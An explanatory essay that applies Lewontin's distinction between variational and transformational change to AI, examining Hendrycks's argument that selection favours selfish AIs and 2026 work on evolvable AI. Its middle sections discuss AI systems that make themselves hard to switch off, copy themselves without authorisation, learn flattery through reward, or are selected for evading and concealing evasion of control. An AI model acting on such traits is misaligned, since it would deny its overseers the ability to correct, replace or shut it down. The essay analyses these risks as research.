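# Variational and transformational change in AI: do AI systems evolve by selection?

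## What is the difference between variational and transformational change?

Variational change and transformational change are two ways a population can change. In variational change, the members stay the same, but some kinds become more common and others become rarer or disappear. In transformational change, the members themselves change. The American geneticist Richard Lewontin (1929–2021) drew this distinction to explain what was new in Darwin's theory of evolution. It matters for artificial intelligence because several writers now hold that AI systems evolve by natural selection, and they use this to predict which traits the systems will have. Companies do replace their AI systems with new ones, which looks like the turnover Darwin described, but they also alter systems that people are already using, which looks more like transformational change.

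### Stars, giraffes and Darwin

Lewontin's clearest example of transformational change, in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (1983), is the evolution of stars. In his sketch, every star has the same life history. It enters the main sequence, the long stage in which it shines steadily, then becomes a red giant, then a white dwarf, and finally burns out. The population of stars changes because each star ages through these stages.

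He also counts the theory of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a French naturalist who wrote half a century before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, as transformational. Lamarck's theory was that giraffes came to have long necks because each giraffe stretched towards the treetops and passed the gain on to its young. The theory includes inheritance, but it is still transformational because every giraffe changes in the same way and no kind of giraffe has to outbreed another. So change in a population with parents and offspring can be of either sort. If each member leaves one slightly altered descendant, the whole population can be replaced without any variant becoming more common than before.

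Darwin started from the fact that the members of a species differ. Some variants persist and others disappear, so the species can change even if no individual does. Lewontin describes this as a conversion of variation in space into variation in time, in which differences among individuals at one moment become a difference between the earlier and later populations.

Variational and transformational change are easy to confuse because both can shift an average by the same amount. Suppose half of a herd of giraffes have necks of 1.8 metres and half have necks of 2.0 metres, for an average of 1.9. If the short-necked giraffes dwindle to a quarter of the herd, the average rises to 1.95 metres, although no neck has grown. If instead every giraffe's neck grows by five centimetres, the average also rises to 1.95. A zoologist who knew only the two averages could not tell these changes apart. The spread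 of neck lengths would help, and a record of individual giraffes would show which had happened.

In the theories Lewontin called "transformational", the forces of change are also wholly internal, and the outside world can only start the process or block it. The stages come in a fixed order, and each is a precondition for the next. He read Marx's theory of history and Freud's and Piaget's theories of the mind this way. In such theories, individuals differ because some have their development arrested at an early stage, as neurotics do in Freud's theory.

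Little of that fits software. AI systems change because engineers change them, and they don't have to pass through a set sequence of stages. But the distinction between members that change and members whose shares of the population change doesn't depend on the idea of inner unfolding, so it still applies to AI. Whether a change comes from inside or outside is a separate question.

### Sober's classroom

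The philosopher Elliott Sober turned Lewontin's distinction between kinds of change into one between kinds of explanation. His example in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) is a classroom in which every child reads at third-grade level. The school may have tested children and admitted only those who already read at that level, or it may have admitted everyone and had a teacher bring each child up to it. Sober calls the first explanation variational and the second developmental, his word for what Lewontin called transformational.

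The teacher's work and the door test both explain the make-up of the room, but only the teacher's work explains why each child reads as they do. When a teacher is the cause, the fact about the room is simply the sum of the facts about the children. The door test explains why the room has no weaker readers, but it doesn't explain why a particular girl reads as she does, because she could already read before she took it. If the school had set a standard too high for her, she would have been kept out, but she would read just as well. The explanation for her reading level has to come from elsewhere, such as her parents or her last school.

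Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, makes the same point with the example of a woman called Rose who prefers blue-eyed partners. Her preference explains why all her partners have had blue eyes, but not why Thom, her current partner, has them.

Sober also made a more controversial claim. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, describes Sober's position as the view that natural selection is in principle unable to explain why an individual organism has its traits rather than that same individual having different ones. The difficulty is that organisms, unlike the schoolchildren, do not exist before selection starts, and selection acted on their ancestors. Sober replies by considering an organism with trait G whose parent also had G, in a population where selection favoured G over its rival B. Had selection favoured B instead, the parent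 would have left either no offspring or offspring with G. In neither case would this very organism have had B. Selection therefore makes no difference to which trait the organism has, and so does not explain why it has that trait.

Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, accepts the counterfactual but denies that it establishes Sober's conclusion. Sober's argument needs the principle that a cause is relevant only if changing it alone would have brought about the alternative. Birch thinks this principle is too strict. Suppose a traveller is stuck in London because of leaves on the line there and a drivers' strike in Paris. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would alone have got the traveller to Paris, but both help explain why the traveller is stuck. Or suppose a dark moth lives where pale moths never survive long enough to breed. If its parents had carried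 the pale gene, the moth would never have existed, so it is false that it would have been pale. The principle then implies that the parents' genes are irrelevant to the moth's colour, which is absurd.

Witteveen, who defends Sober's side, answers that critics such as Birch misunderstand this type of question. Someone who asks why a moth is dark rather than pale assumes that the moth exists and is either dark or pale, so a story in which the moth never exists doesn't answer the question.

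This dispute doesn't need to be settled here, because it concerns only individuals that selection helped bring into existence. Both sides agree that selecting among things that already exist, as in the classroom example, explains which ones make up the selected group but not why each has the traits it has. If a hospital picks one finished AI system over another because it makes fewer mistakes, that choice helps explain which systems are in use, but not why the chosen system makes few mistakes, which depends on how its developers built it.

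Selection can affect the origin of traits as well as their spread. The botanist Hugo de Vries called natural selection "only a sieve" because a change has to exist before anything can select it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who quotes the remark in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, thinks it understates the role of selection. When selection makes a variant common, more individuals carry it, and the next useful change can arise in any of them. A complicated organ that needs many such steps might never appear in a population where the early steps stayed rare.

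### From sorting to natural selection

A door test run once is a long way from evolution. Lewontin's best-known statement of what evolution by natural selection takes, which Godfrey-Smith reproduces, has three conditions:

- **Variation:** the members of a species differ in their traits.
- **Heredity:** offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
- **Differential fitness:** different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

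Lewontin took these conditions to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient. Godfrey-Smith points out that they require neither genes nor that new variants arise at random, so selection can work on variation that is already biased towards useful traits. The conditions are therefore easy to apply to culture, firms and software.

They are not quite sufficient, though. Godfrey-Smith adapts a small counterexample from the philosopher Robert Brandon. Two large and two small organisms reproduce without sex. The large pair leave three young between them, two large and one small, and the small pair leave a single small one. Size varies, offspring tend to take after their parents, and the large organisms reproduce more. But the new generation again consists of two large and two small. Greater success pushed average size up, and a slippage between parent and child pushed it down by the same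 amount. Both of Lewontin's kinds of change were at work at once in that little population, in opposite directions. (The Price equation, which biologists use to put a number on each, comes later.)

The fitness condition is also loose, because it does not specify why some variants leave more offspring. Lightning might have struck the small ones. In *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection* (1986), the palaeontologists Vrba and Gould address this by distinguishing sorting from selection. Sorting is the fact that some variants fare better than others in births and deaths, whatever the cause. Selection is a causal process that can produce sorting. Two years earlier, in *Individuals, hierarchies and processes*, Vrba and Eldredge had stressed that selection is only one of several possible causes. Variants at one level, such as organisms, can also become more or less common because of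 what happens at the level below, among genes, or at the level above, among whole species.

If a company that makes an unusually blunt chatbot goes bankrupt over a bad property deal and its chatbot disappears, the share of blunt chatbots falls. This is sorting, and its cause is at the level of firms. It is not selection against bluntness, because bluntness played no part in the bankruptcy. The chatbot's disappearance is therefore no reason to expect the next blunt chatbot to fail.

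Even when a trait seems to be the reason for success, it is easy to pick the wrong trait. In Lewontin's example, an experimenter picks rats up by the tail, counts how often they bite, calls the count "aggressivity", and breeds from the rats at one end of the scale. The experimenter then reports having changed the animals' aggression, but the rats that bit more may only have had more sensitive tails.

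Godfrey-Smith is a little suspicious of any sharp line between selection and accident, because events that biologists call accidental also have ordinary physical causes, and the difference is in how much of a pattern there is in who does well. He may be right about biology, but the line is still worth keeping for AI, because a forecast that systems with some trait will spread depends on the trait causing the spread. Evidence that systems with the trait spread in the past is not enough to establish that the trait was the cause.

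### Is variational change peculiar to life?

Lewontin wrote in 1983 that no historical process other than the evolution of living things has the variational form, "at least as far as we know". He considered all theories of human history transformational, since they describe each culture as passing through stages, usually because the people in it change. He later made a similar complaint about Darwinian theories of culture.

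Taken literally, the claim looks too strong, as Sober's classroom example shows. A school that tightens its entrance test every year will have better and better readers, and the change in its intake will be entirely variational. Lewontin needs a way to distinguish filtering from change that accumulates over generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* suggests one. Children who pick out the red candies and leave the green ones are selecting, but this is not natural selection, because candies do not form lineages that reproduce themselves. The candies left in the bowl have no descendants, so nothing builds up from one round to the next.

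With that added, Lewontin's claim becomes more defensible, but also one that new facts could overturn, as his own hedge allows. AI systems are an obvious candidate for a counterexample, since developers commonly build new versions out of old ones and the versions then compete for users. Lewontin had no occasion in 1983 to consider whether chains of versions are lineages in the relevant sense, or how much of the change comes from competition between them.

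Lewontin spends most of his essay on a qualification about organisms themselves. In classical Darwinism, the organism is a passive object. Internal forces produce variations without regard to its needs, and an external environment with its own laws determines which variations survive. Lewontin thought Darwin had been right to separate the internal and external forces, but that biology now had to reunite them because organisms help make the environments that select them. Beavers, for example, flood valleys. White pines in New England cast such deep shade that their own seedlings cannot grow beneath them, so hardwoods replace them.

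He put the point in two pairs of equations. Let O stand for the organism and E for its environment, and let f and g be whatever rules govern how each of them changes over time. The classical picture is

dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(E),

in which the organism responds to the environment while the environment goes its own way. Lewontin replaces the second equation:

dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(O, E).

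In Lewontin's account, organism and environment change each other. For the land-dwelling ancestor of the sea lion, water was at first a marginal habitat and had little effect on selection. A slight change in the animal made water a larger part of its life. Selection then favoured different limbs, which took the animal further into the water. Lewontin concludes that the organism is both a subject and an object of its own evolution.

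Evolution remains variational, not transformational, when organisms change their own environment. A beaver that builds a dam changes which beavers will do well in the valley, but the population still changes because some beavers succeed and others fail. However, the direction of selection cannot be inferred by treating the environment as fixed.

### Models, weights and copies

Applying Lewontin's question to AI systems requires a few terms. A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer, using a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on a very large number of examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, until the developers stop and save the result as a file. Fine-tuning is a further and usually much shorter round of training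 that starts from existing weights and changes the model's behaviour, for example to make it more polite or better at tax law.

Deploying a model means making it available to users. The company's computers load the weights into memory, and each loaded instance that answers requests is a running copy. A popular model may have thousands of running copies at once, all with the same weights. The company can shut them all down. It can also load different weights under the same product name, and a user who sees only a chat window may not notice the change.

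Suppose a survey finds that chatbots are, on average, more flattering than they were a year ago. The flattering ones may have won users while the blunt ones lost so many that their makers withdrew them. Or the same chatbots may still be there, with the same names and mostly the same users, but each company fine-tuned its own to flatter more. The survey's average would be the same in both cases, as it was with the giraffes. When AI systems differ from last year's, we therefore have to ask whether other systems displaced the old ones or the same ones changed.

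## What do Darwinian accounts of AI claim, and which kind of change do they need?

The fullest Darwinian account of AI is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher at the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI systems of the future will tend to be selfish, even if nobody intends it. In 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher gave a related warning about AI that can evolve. Both accounts use "evolution" when some systems displace others and also when existing systems are altered. Some of their conclusions hold for either kind of change, but others hold only if some systems displace others.

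### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from two premises. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens the measures they take for safety. And natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the AI agents with the most influence will probably be selfish. (An agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal, such as running an advertising campaign, with little supervision.)

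An agent is "selfish" in this technical sense if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, even if it intends nothing. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions. By the same standard, an AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed has behaved selfishly, even if it has no idea what a person is. The definition is broad enough that an AI can meet it without being deceptive or seeking power.

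Hendrycks adapts Lewontin's three conditions to argue that selection will act on AI. He expects variation because companies, armies and private users want different things from their AIs and will fine-tune them accordingly. He expects what he calls retention because developers build new AIs out of old ones. He also expects AI systems to differ in fitness, by which he means how far a system propagates through copying, adoption by users or imitation.

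The argument that selection makes AIs selfish depends on which traits help an AI to propagate. Being useful helps, but so does only appearing useful. An AI that is built into a company's daily work is more likely to be running next year than one that is easy to switch off. An agent told "don't break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second will do better whenever breaking the law is advantageous. Hendrycks thinks that a few responsible developers cannot prevent this, because others will build less scrupulous agents that outcompete theirs.

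He also counts it as natural selection when buyers and developers under pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, even though people are doing the choosing. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, think this is closer to domestication, in which breeders can favour docility.

### Retention without reproduction

Lewontin required heredity, but Hendrycks requires only that "future iterations of individuals tend to resemble previous iterations". A new AI meets this condition if its developers copied an earlier one, or if it learned from an earlier one or was influenced by it in any way. Even a model trained from scratch qualifies, because its developers reuse datasets and network designs that worked before. Hendrycks says explicitly that this kind of retention does not require reproduction. His example is that modern chemistry descends from alchemy, even though ideas have nothing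 like chromosomes.

This is loose enough that a product can satisfy it without anyone copying or replacing it. Suppose a bank's engineers patch its only customer-service chatbot every Friday. Each version closely resembles the last, so there is retention. If ten banks do this with ten different chatbots, there is also variation. But as long as each bank keeps its own chatbot and its own customers, no kind of chatbot becomes more common relative to the others, and all the change is transformational. As with Lamarck's giraffes, the change is still transformational even if we call each patched version a new generation.

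Hendrycks could correctly reply that he never claimed retention was enough, and that the ten banks fail his third condition. However, when fitness differs only slightly, all three conditions still hold, and it is easy to mistakenly credit selection with all the change, including the engineers' Friday work.

Retention differs from heredity in another way. A flattering chatbot might take most of a blunt one's users. If both companies then trained new models from scratch on much the same internet text, both models might turn out moderately polite. Each would resemble its predecessor in countless ways, so retention would hold. But the difference that attracted users would be gone, and their preference would have had no effect on how the new chatbots behave. Under Lewontin's wording, this case is not heredity, because neither new model is closer in politeness to its own predecessor than to the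 rival's predecessor.

Hendrycks defends the loose condition by appealing to the Price equation, which he says needs only similarity between iterations. But the equation is an identity that splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to sorting and a part due to change within lineages. It also holds for the ten banks, where the part due to sorting is zero. So the equation can apply to AI even if selection causes none of the change.

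### Patching Chrome and abandoning Internet Explorer

Hendrycks applies his three conditions to scientific theories, languages, musical genres and legal systems, among other things, but his most detailed example of evolution in technology is the web browser. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator displayed simple pages. Later ones, such as Google's Chrome, attracted users by adding video, tabs and pop-up blockers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer became slow and incompatible with many websites, and got a reputation for being insecure. People stopped using it, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Hendrycks adds that browsers "evolve on a weekly basis by patching bugs and fixing security vulnerabilities".

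The weekly patches are transformational change. When Google fixes a security hole in Chrome, the same browser on the same computers becomes safer, and no other browser has to lose users. Adding tabs to a browser that people already have is also transformational. The end of Internet Explorer, by contrast, was variational. Its users switched to other browsers, so the average browser in use became faster without anyone having to speed up Internet Explorer.

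These changes affected each other. New features helped Chrome win users, and companies presumably add features partly to avoid losing users. It still matters how much of the improvement came from each kind of change. If nine-tenths of it came from patches and new features, a theory of which browsers die out would directly explain only the other tenth. Hendrycks doesn't estimate the proportions.

Internet Explorer is also a good example of sorting that isn't selection for quality. Hendrycks mentions that Microsoft prevented users from removing the browser and required it for access to certain websites. These restrictions kept up its market share, largely regardless of how well it worked.

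Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, is harder to classify because Microsoft built it on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Microsoft changed its product if we count browsers by the company that offers them, but Google's code displaced Microsoft's if we count them by their code. Imitation can also be described in both ways. When TikTok's competitors began to push short clips on their own users, the format spread, but only because each of those apps changed. Hendrycks describes Chrome as propagating its information, which suggests that he is counting code and designs, although his forecasts are mostly about agents.

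### "Without developmental bias"

In an appendix, Hendrycks states the conditions more strictly, following Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. They concern a single trait, Z, in a population with discrete generations, and together they are sufficient for Z to evolve by natural selection:

- Individuals vary in Z.
- Z covaries with the quantity of information that individuals leave behind, and it does so partly because Z is a cause of how much they leave.
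- The population can retain the variation, and can retain it "without developmental bias".

The second condition excludes the case of the blunt chatbot whose maker went bankrupt over a property deal, since bluntness didn't cause the chatbot's disappearance. The third requires the variation to last, so it also excludes the case of the two companies whose new models came out equally polite. The final phrase most naturally means that nothing may systematically push Z up or down between generations. Such a push cancelled the effect of selection in Brandon's population of large and small organisms.

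Copying passes this test because every running copy has the same weights. Retraining usually fails it because retraining is meant to push some trait in a chosen direction.

Suppose two chatbots each have half of the users, and one scores 8 out of 10 for flattery while the other scores 4. The average across users is 6. Users like flattery, so the first chatbot's share rises to three-quarters, which by itself would raise the average to 7. But after complaints, both companies retrain their chatbots to score two points lower, and the average falls to 5. All three conditions in Hendrycks's main text were met, since the chatbots varied, each new version resembled the old one, and flattery won users. Those conditions are therefore not enough to predict that flattery will increase.

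Selection still contributed a whole point in the example, and Hendrycks presents the strict conditions as sufficient, not necessary. But when retraining breaks the third condition, they no longer guarantee that the trait selection favours will become more common.

Retraining can also push in the same direction as selection. Hendrycks points out that people who train an AI reward the answers they believe to be true. When they are mistaken, they reward false answers, and the AI may learn to tell people what they want to hear. Every chatbot could then become more flattering without any user switching to another one. I think Hendrycks's argument is strongest for traits that no developer measures or tries to change, because these may pass from version to version with little bias unless retraining disturbs them by accident. An AI's slight tendency to make itself hard to replace might be one such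 trait, at least until somebody notices it.

### Which of Hendrycks's conclusions need sorting?

The claim in his title doesn't depend on whether AI systems change variationally or transformationally. Selection "favours AIs over humans", in his sense, when employers give machines the work that people used to do. This is sorting between humans and AIs rather than among AI systems, so it could happen even if there were only one AI system, which its owner retrained every night.

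Hendrycks's claim that responsible developers cannot prevent a bad outcome is different. Suppose half of all developers build scrupulous agents and half do not, and each company keeps its own customers. The scrupulous agents can then stay scrupulous through any number of updates. Things get worse only if the unscrupulous agents take business from them, or if the responsible companies drop their scruples to keep up. His talk of competition covers both. The second is retraining under competitive pressure. It might well have the same bad result, but it depends on what developers decide to do about traits they know of. We can't predict those decisions from Lewontin's conditions; we'd need to know about the companies, their customers and the law.

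The argument about self-preservation depends even more on sorting. An AI that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off, but the product may last while its traits change. A hospital that cannot do without its scheduling agent can still let the supplier retrain it, and the retraining may remove the behavior that made the agent hard to switch off. Hendrycks's conclusion follows only if the trait lasts too, either because the weights don't change or because each round of retraining preserves it.

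Hendrycks also argues from history that competition has been eroding safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Today's systems learn from data, and even their makers don't fully understand them. This loss of transparency is real, but it is weak evidence of selection among AI systems, because it would also have happened if researchers had replaced one method with a better one.

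The speed of AI development raises a similar problem. Hendrycks imagines AIs that modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and he thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. This speed matters for selection only if variants compete along the way. A lone agent that rewrites itself a thousand times an hour changes very fast, but not by selection, because it has no competitors.

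He says that anyone who accepts that selection will occur but considers it negligible has to argue that AIs will adapt slowly, with few different agents and little competition. But selection could also be negligible among numerous, competitive and quickly adapting AIs if retraining accounted for nearly all of the change in their traits.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, is about systems that they think may soon emerge. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions "can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment, and human control erodes.

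A form of breeding is already used in AI. The Brighter Side of News, in *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, lists some of the paper's examples, including Promptbreeder, which improves the instructions people give a language model by repeatedly varying them and selecting among the results. The change is variational if we treat the instructions as the population, since good wordings displace bad ones. But if a company used the method to improve its only chatbot, that chatbot would change without displacing another.

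Müller and colleagues are more worried about ecosystems, where they think selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception. Their evidence includes Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than thirty years ago. Programs in Tierra copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and Ray gave them no goals. Parasites evolved that skipped the computationally demanding steps of copying and took what they needed from nearby programs. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then other parasites evolved that exploited the first ones. Later, cooperative programs appeared, and cheats invaded them.

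Tierra shows that variational change in software can produce selfish behaviour without anyone wanting it. It is very different from a commercial chatbot, though, because the company that owns a chatbot normally decides how many copies to run and what to change in them. This difference may be shrinking. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, or copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but they think it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. Self-copying matters to Lewontin's distinction because systems that copy themselves could become more common without any retraining.

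The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argues in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help systems escape control, much as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. This argument needs variational change. If the authorities removed most of the AIs that were copying themselves across the internet, the survivors would tend to be the ones that were best at hiding, and their copies would hide well too. Retraining an evasive model is transformational change, because it alters the model itself. It might stop the evasion or only teach the model to conceal it, and we would have to study the training to find out which.

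Some of their other warnings would hold even if AI systems changed only through retraining. Farmers have bred animals for traits that don't help the animals escape human control, but AI developers want more intelligence, which could help a system deceive people. Müller and colleagues present this as a danger of breeding, but a company that made a single model cleverer every year would face it too. They also argue that people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, and that such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Someone testing one retrained model would have this problem just as much as someone choosing among a hundred variants.

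The HUN-REN Centre also warns that an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. This requires copying but not variation, because a large enough number of identical copies would have the same effect.

### Acquired traits and improvement by design

Organisms mostly have to wait for random mutations to produce something useful. Müller and colleagues think AI could evolve much faster, because it could inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design. A system could write what it had learned into the weights or files from which its successors start. Developers, or the systems themselves, could merge two models or transfer an adapter (a small set of additional weights that gives a model a new skill) from one model to another. A language model might even predict what abilities it needs in order to replicate, and find the code for them.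 Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) likens this to the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from quite different lineages.

All of these begin as transformational change. A system that learns something and keeps it has changed, and no other system has had to lose ground. Variational change comes in if the systems that have learned something useful then spread at the expense of the rest. (An adapter can also spread in its own right, as a resistance gene does, while the systems that take it up are changing.)

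Inheriting acquired traits could weaken selection or strengthen it. If every agent could quickly learn the best trick in use and pass it on, they would all soon have it, leaving no difference for selection to act on. If only a few agents learned it, they might differ from the others far more than a random mutation would have made them, and selection could be stronger than in biology.

Either way, AI could still change very quickly, but the claim that it would quickly become selfish needs more support. When someone improves a system by design, the direction of change depends on what the designer wants. If the designer is an AI working out how to replicate, it is already trying to replicate, and something else has to explain why. The explanation could be selection in an earlier ecosystem, but it could also be the AI's training or an instruction from a user.

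The remedies Müller and colleagues propose mostly target variational change. They want to restrict replication, treat model variants as genetic material and alter selection pressures so that deception isn't favored. Restricting replication would do little to stop a company from retraining its own popular chatbot to be manipulative, because retraining doesn't require replication.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to tell when an AI that its owner periodically updates has become a population of agents on which selection can act. They would check whether the system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in a heritable form, what produces variation, what exerts selection, and what access the system has to the outside world. They sum this up in the question "Can this system become a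 lineage?" But a chatbot that its maker patches every week is already a lineage, if a lineage is a chain of versions. Selection requires several lineages, some of which spread more than others because of how they differ.

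## By what routes do deployed AI systems change?

Companies change deployed AI systems by training new models, training old ones further, editing a model's instructions, or withdrawing a model. Users can also move to another supplier, and people can copy a model whose weights are public. Selection can act through only some of these routes.

To classify the routes we have to decide what to count. Here a member of the population is anything that users or programmers can ask for by name, such as ChatGPT or one numbered version of Google's Gemini, and its share is its share of total use. (Counting sets of weights instead would change some of the answers, because an updated model might then be a new individual.)

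A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the user's words. A router is a program that sends each request to one of several models. Open weights are weights that a developer has published for anyone to download.

| Route | Kind of change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model trained from scratch | Mixed | Under a new name, it has to take use from older models. Behind an old name, it changes what existing users get. |
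| Further training of an existing model | Transformational | The model itself behaves differently afterwards. If the developer offers the result under a new name, it counts as a new model. |
| Changed system prompt | Transformational | The weights stay the same, but the product behaves differently for everyone who uses it. |
| Changed router | Mixed | The product changes because some of the models behind it answer more of the requests than before. |
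| In-place update | Transformational | The product keeps its name and its users while its behaviour changes. |
| Retirement | Variational | One variant disappears and others take over its use. It is mixed if the company sends requests for the old name to a successor. |
| Users switching supplier | Variational | Shares change while the products stay as they are. |
| Copying of open weights | Variational | Each copy in use adds to the share of one variant. It becomes mixed once people fine-tune their copies. |

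The router is the hardest case to classify. Suppose an assistant sends 80% of its requests to a blunt model and 20% to a gentle one, and the company changes the split to half and half. The assistant has become gentler, so the change is transformational if the unit we track is the assistant. If we track the models instead, the change is variational, because only their shares of the requests have changed.

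Switching supplier is the clearest variational route. When a bank moves its customer service from one company's model to another's, the mix of models in use changes even if neither model does. Whether this is selection for a particular trait depends on why the bank switched. If it switched because of price, the switch is not evidence that customers prefer a trait such as politeness.

Open weights differ from the other routes because the developer loses control of the copies. A company that runs its own model can change it if it turns out to flatter people. If a downloaded model has the same problem, its developer can publish a better version, but the old one disappears only as people stop running it.

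### How one update reaches every user

A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or of another company, and users send it requests over the internet. Most people use a website or an app. Programmers use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send the requests. Each API request includes the name of a model, and the company decides which weights that name refers to.

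Some model names refer to dated snapshots, whose weights never change. Others are moving aliases, which refer to whatever version the company currently prefers. According to the Gemini API changelog, Google switched the alias "gemini-flash-latest" to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on January 21, 2026, and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19. Software that used this alias got two new models in four months without any change to its code.

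Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now gives each improved version a new name and doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing one, according to its *Model IDs and versioning*. Some earlier models also have aliases that point to the latest dated snapshot. Without changing a model's name, Anthropic may still change the router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) or the procedure that picks each word from the model's probabilities. It warns that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

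Companies can alter a hosted model in many other ways. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, changes to the system prompt, further reinforcement learning (training by reward), quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money) and distillation (training one model to imitate another). *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that with ordinary software, by contrast, programmers who build on someone else's code normally choose when to adopt a new version.

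A company may try an update on a small group of users first and then extend it to everyone over hours or days. During the rollout, two versions are in use, and the company can compare them and drop one. Once the rollout is complete, all the running copies have the same weights, so selection has no differences among them to act on. They are like Lewontin's stars, which all go through the same stages. The number of running copies is therefore a poor guide to how much selection there can be. A million identical copies are a single variant, and selection can act only between that variant and others, such as a rival company's model.

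### Evidence of silent change

Developers don't announce every change, so researchers have tried to detect changes from outside. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the researchers told the models to reason step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of the numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had largely stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

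The first version of the study had used only primes, and the fall looked even larger. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's score had gone from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that a model could get a perfect score on this test by always answering "prime". When they tried 500 numbers that weren't prime, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither version usually checked for divisors. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost any ability.

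The revised test, with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, only partly answers this objection. The March version did well on it, but many of the non-primes were easy because Chen and colleagues had drawn them at random, so some were even or ended in 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors. The June version called nearly 99% of the numbers non-prime, so its score of 51.1% was about what it would have got by giving the same answer every time. Still, both sides agree that GPT-4's behaviour changed greatly in three months.

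Random variation alone doesn't explain this change. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that when Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the same version twice, the answers disagreed only 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other. Chen and colleagues' study shows how much a customer's results could change if an alias moved from the March model to the June one. It doesn't show that OpenAI secretly altered a fixed version, because OpenAI offered the two models as separate snapshots.

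Someone has to keep checking a model to catch changes made under a name that is supposed to be stable. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to do this. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and some APIs report the highest of these probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each a provider's service for a particular model) every hour for more than four months and looked for sudden shifts in the probabilities. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

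They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. A published file of weights doesn't change, but a company that hosts the model can compress it or run it with different software. The method can't distinguish such changes from new weights, and in one case the cause was probably superficial. Nebius, one of the hosting companies, replied that it makes changes regularly but wouldn't give details.

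Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some evidence that companies can keep the model behind a fixed name unchanged when they want to. However, the researchers could monitor only services that report probabilities, which were 23% of those they could reach on a large marketplace for models, so the rate of change they found may not hold for the rest.

The evidence on moving aliases, which a provider can point to a new model, is less reassuring. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's models respond to users with delusions or conspiracy theories. A second AI model played the user for 20 turns, and graders counted harmful responses, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as pushing back. In October 2025 they tested "gpt-5-chat-latest", an alias that OpenAI provides to let outsiders study the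 model in ChatGPT. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed since an August test of the same alias. The August figures came from an earlier project, SpiralBench, so differences in procedure could explain part of the gap.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's API with the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. On the website, it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. If the weights were the same, as the researchers assume, the difference must come from what surrounds the model, such as the system prompt and filters. In that case, a company could make a chatbot much safer or more dangerous without retraining it. A change to the system prompt can also be a mistake or sabotage. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version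 of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

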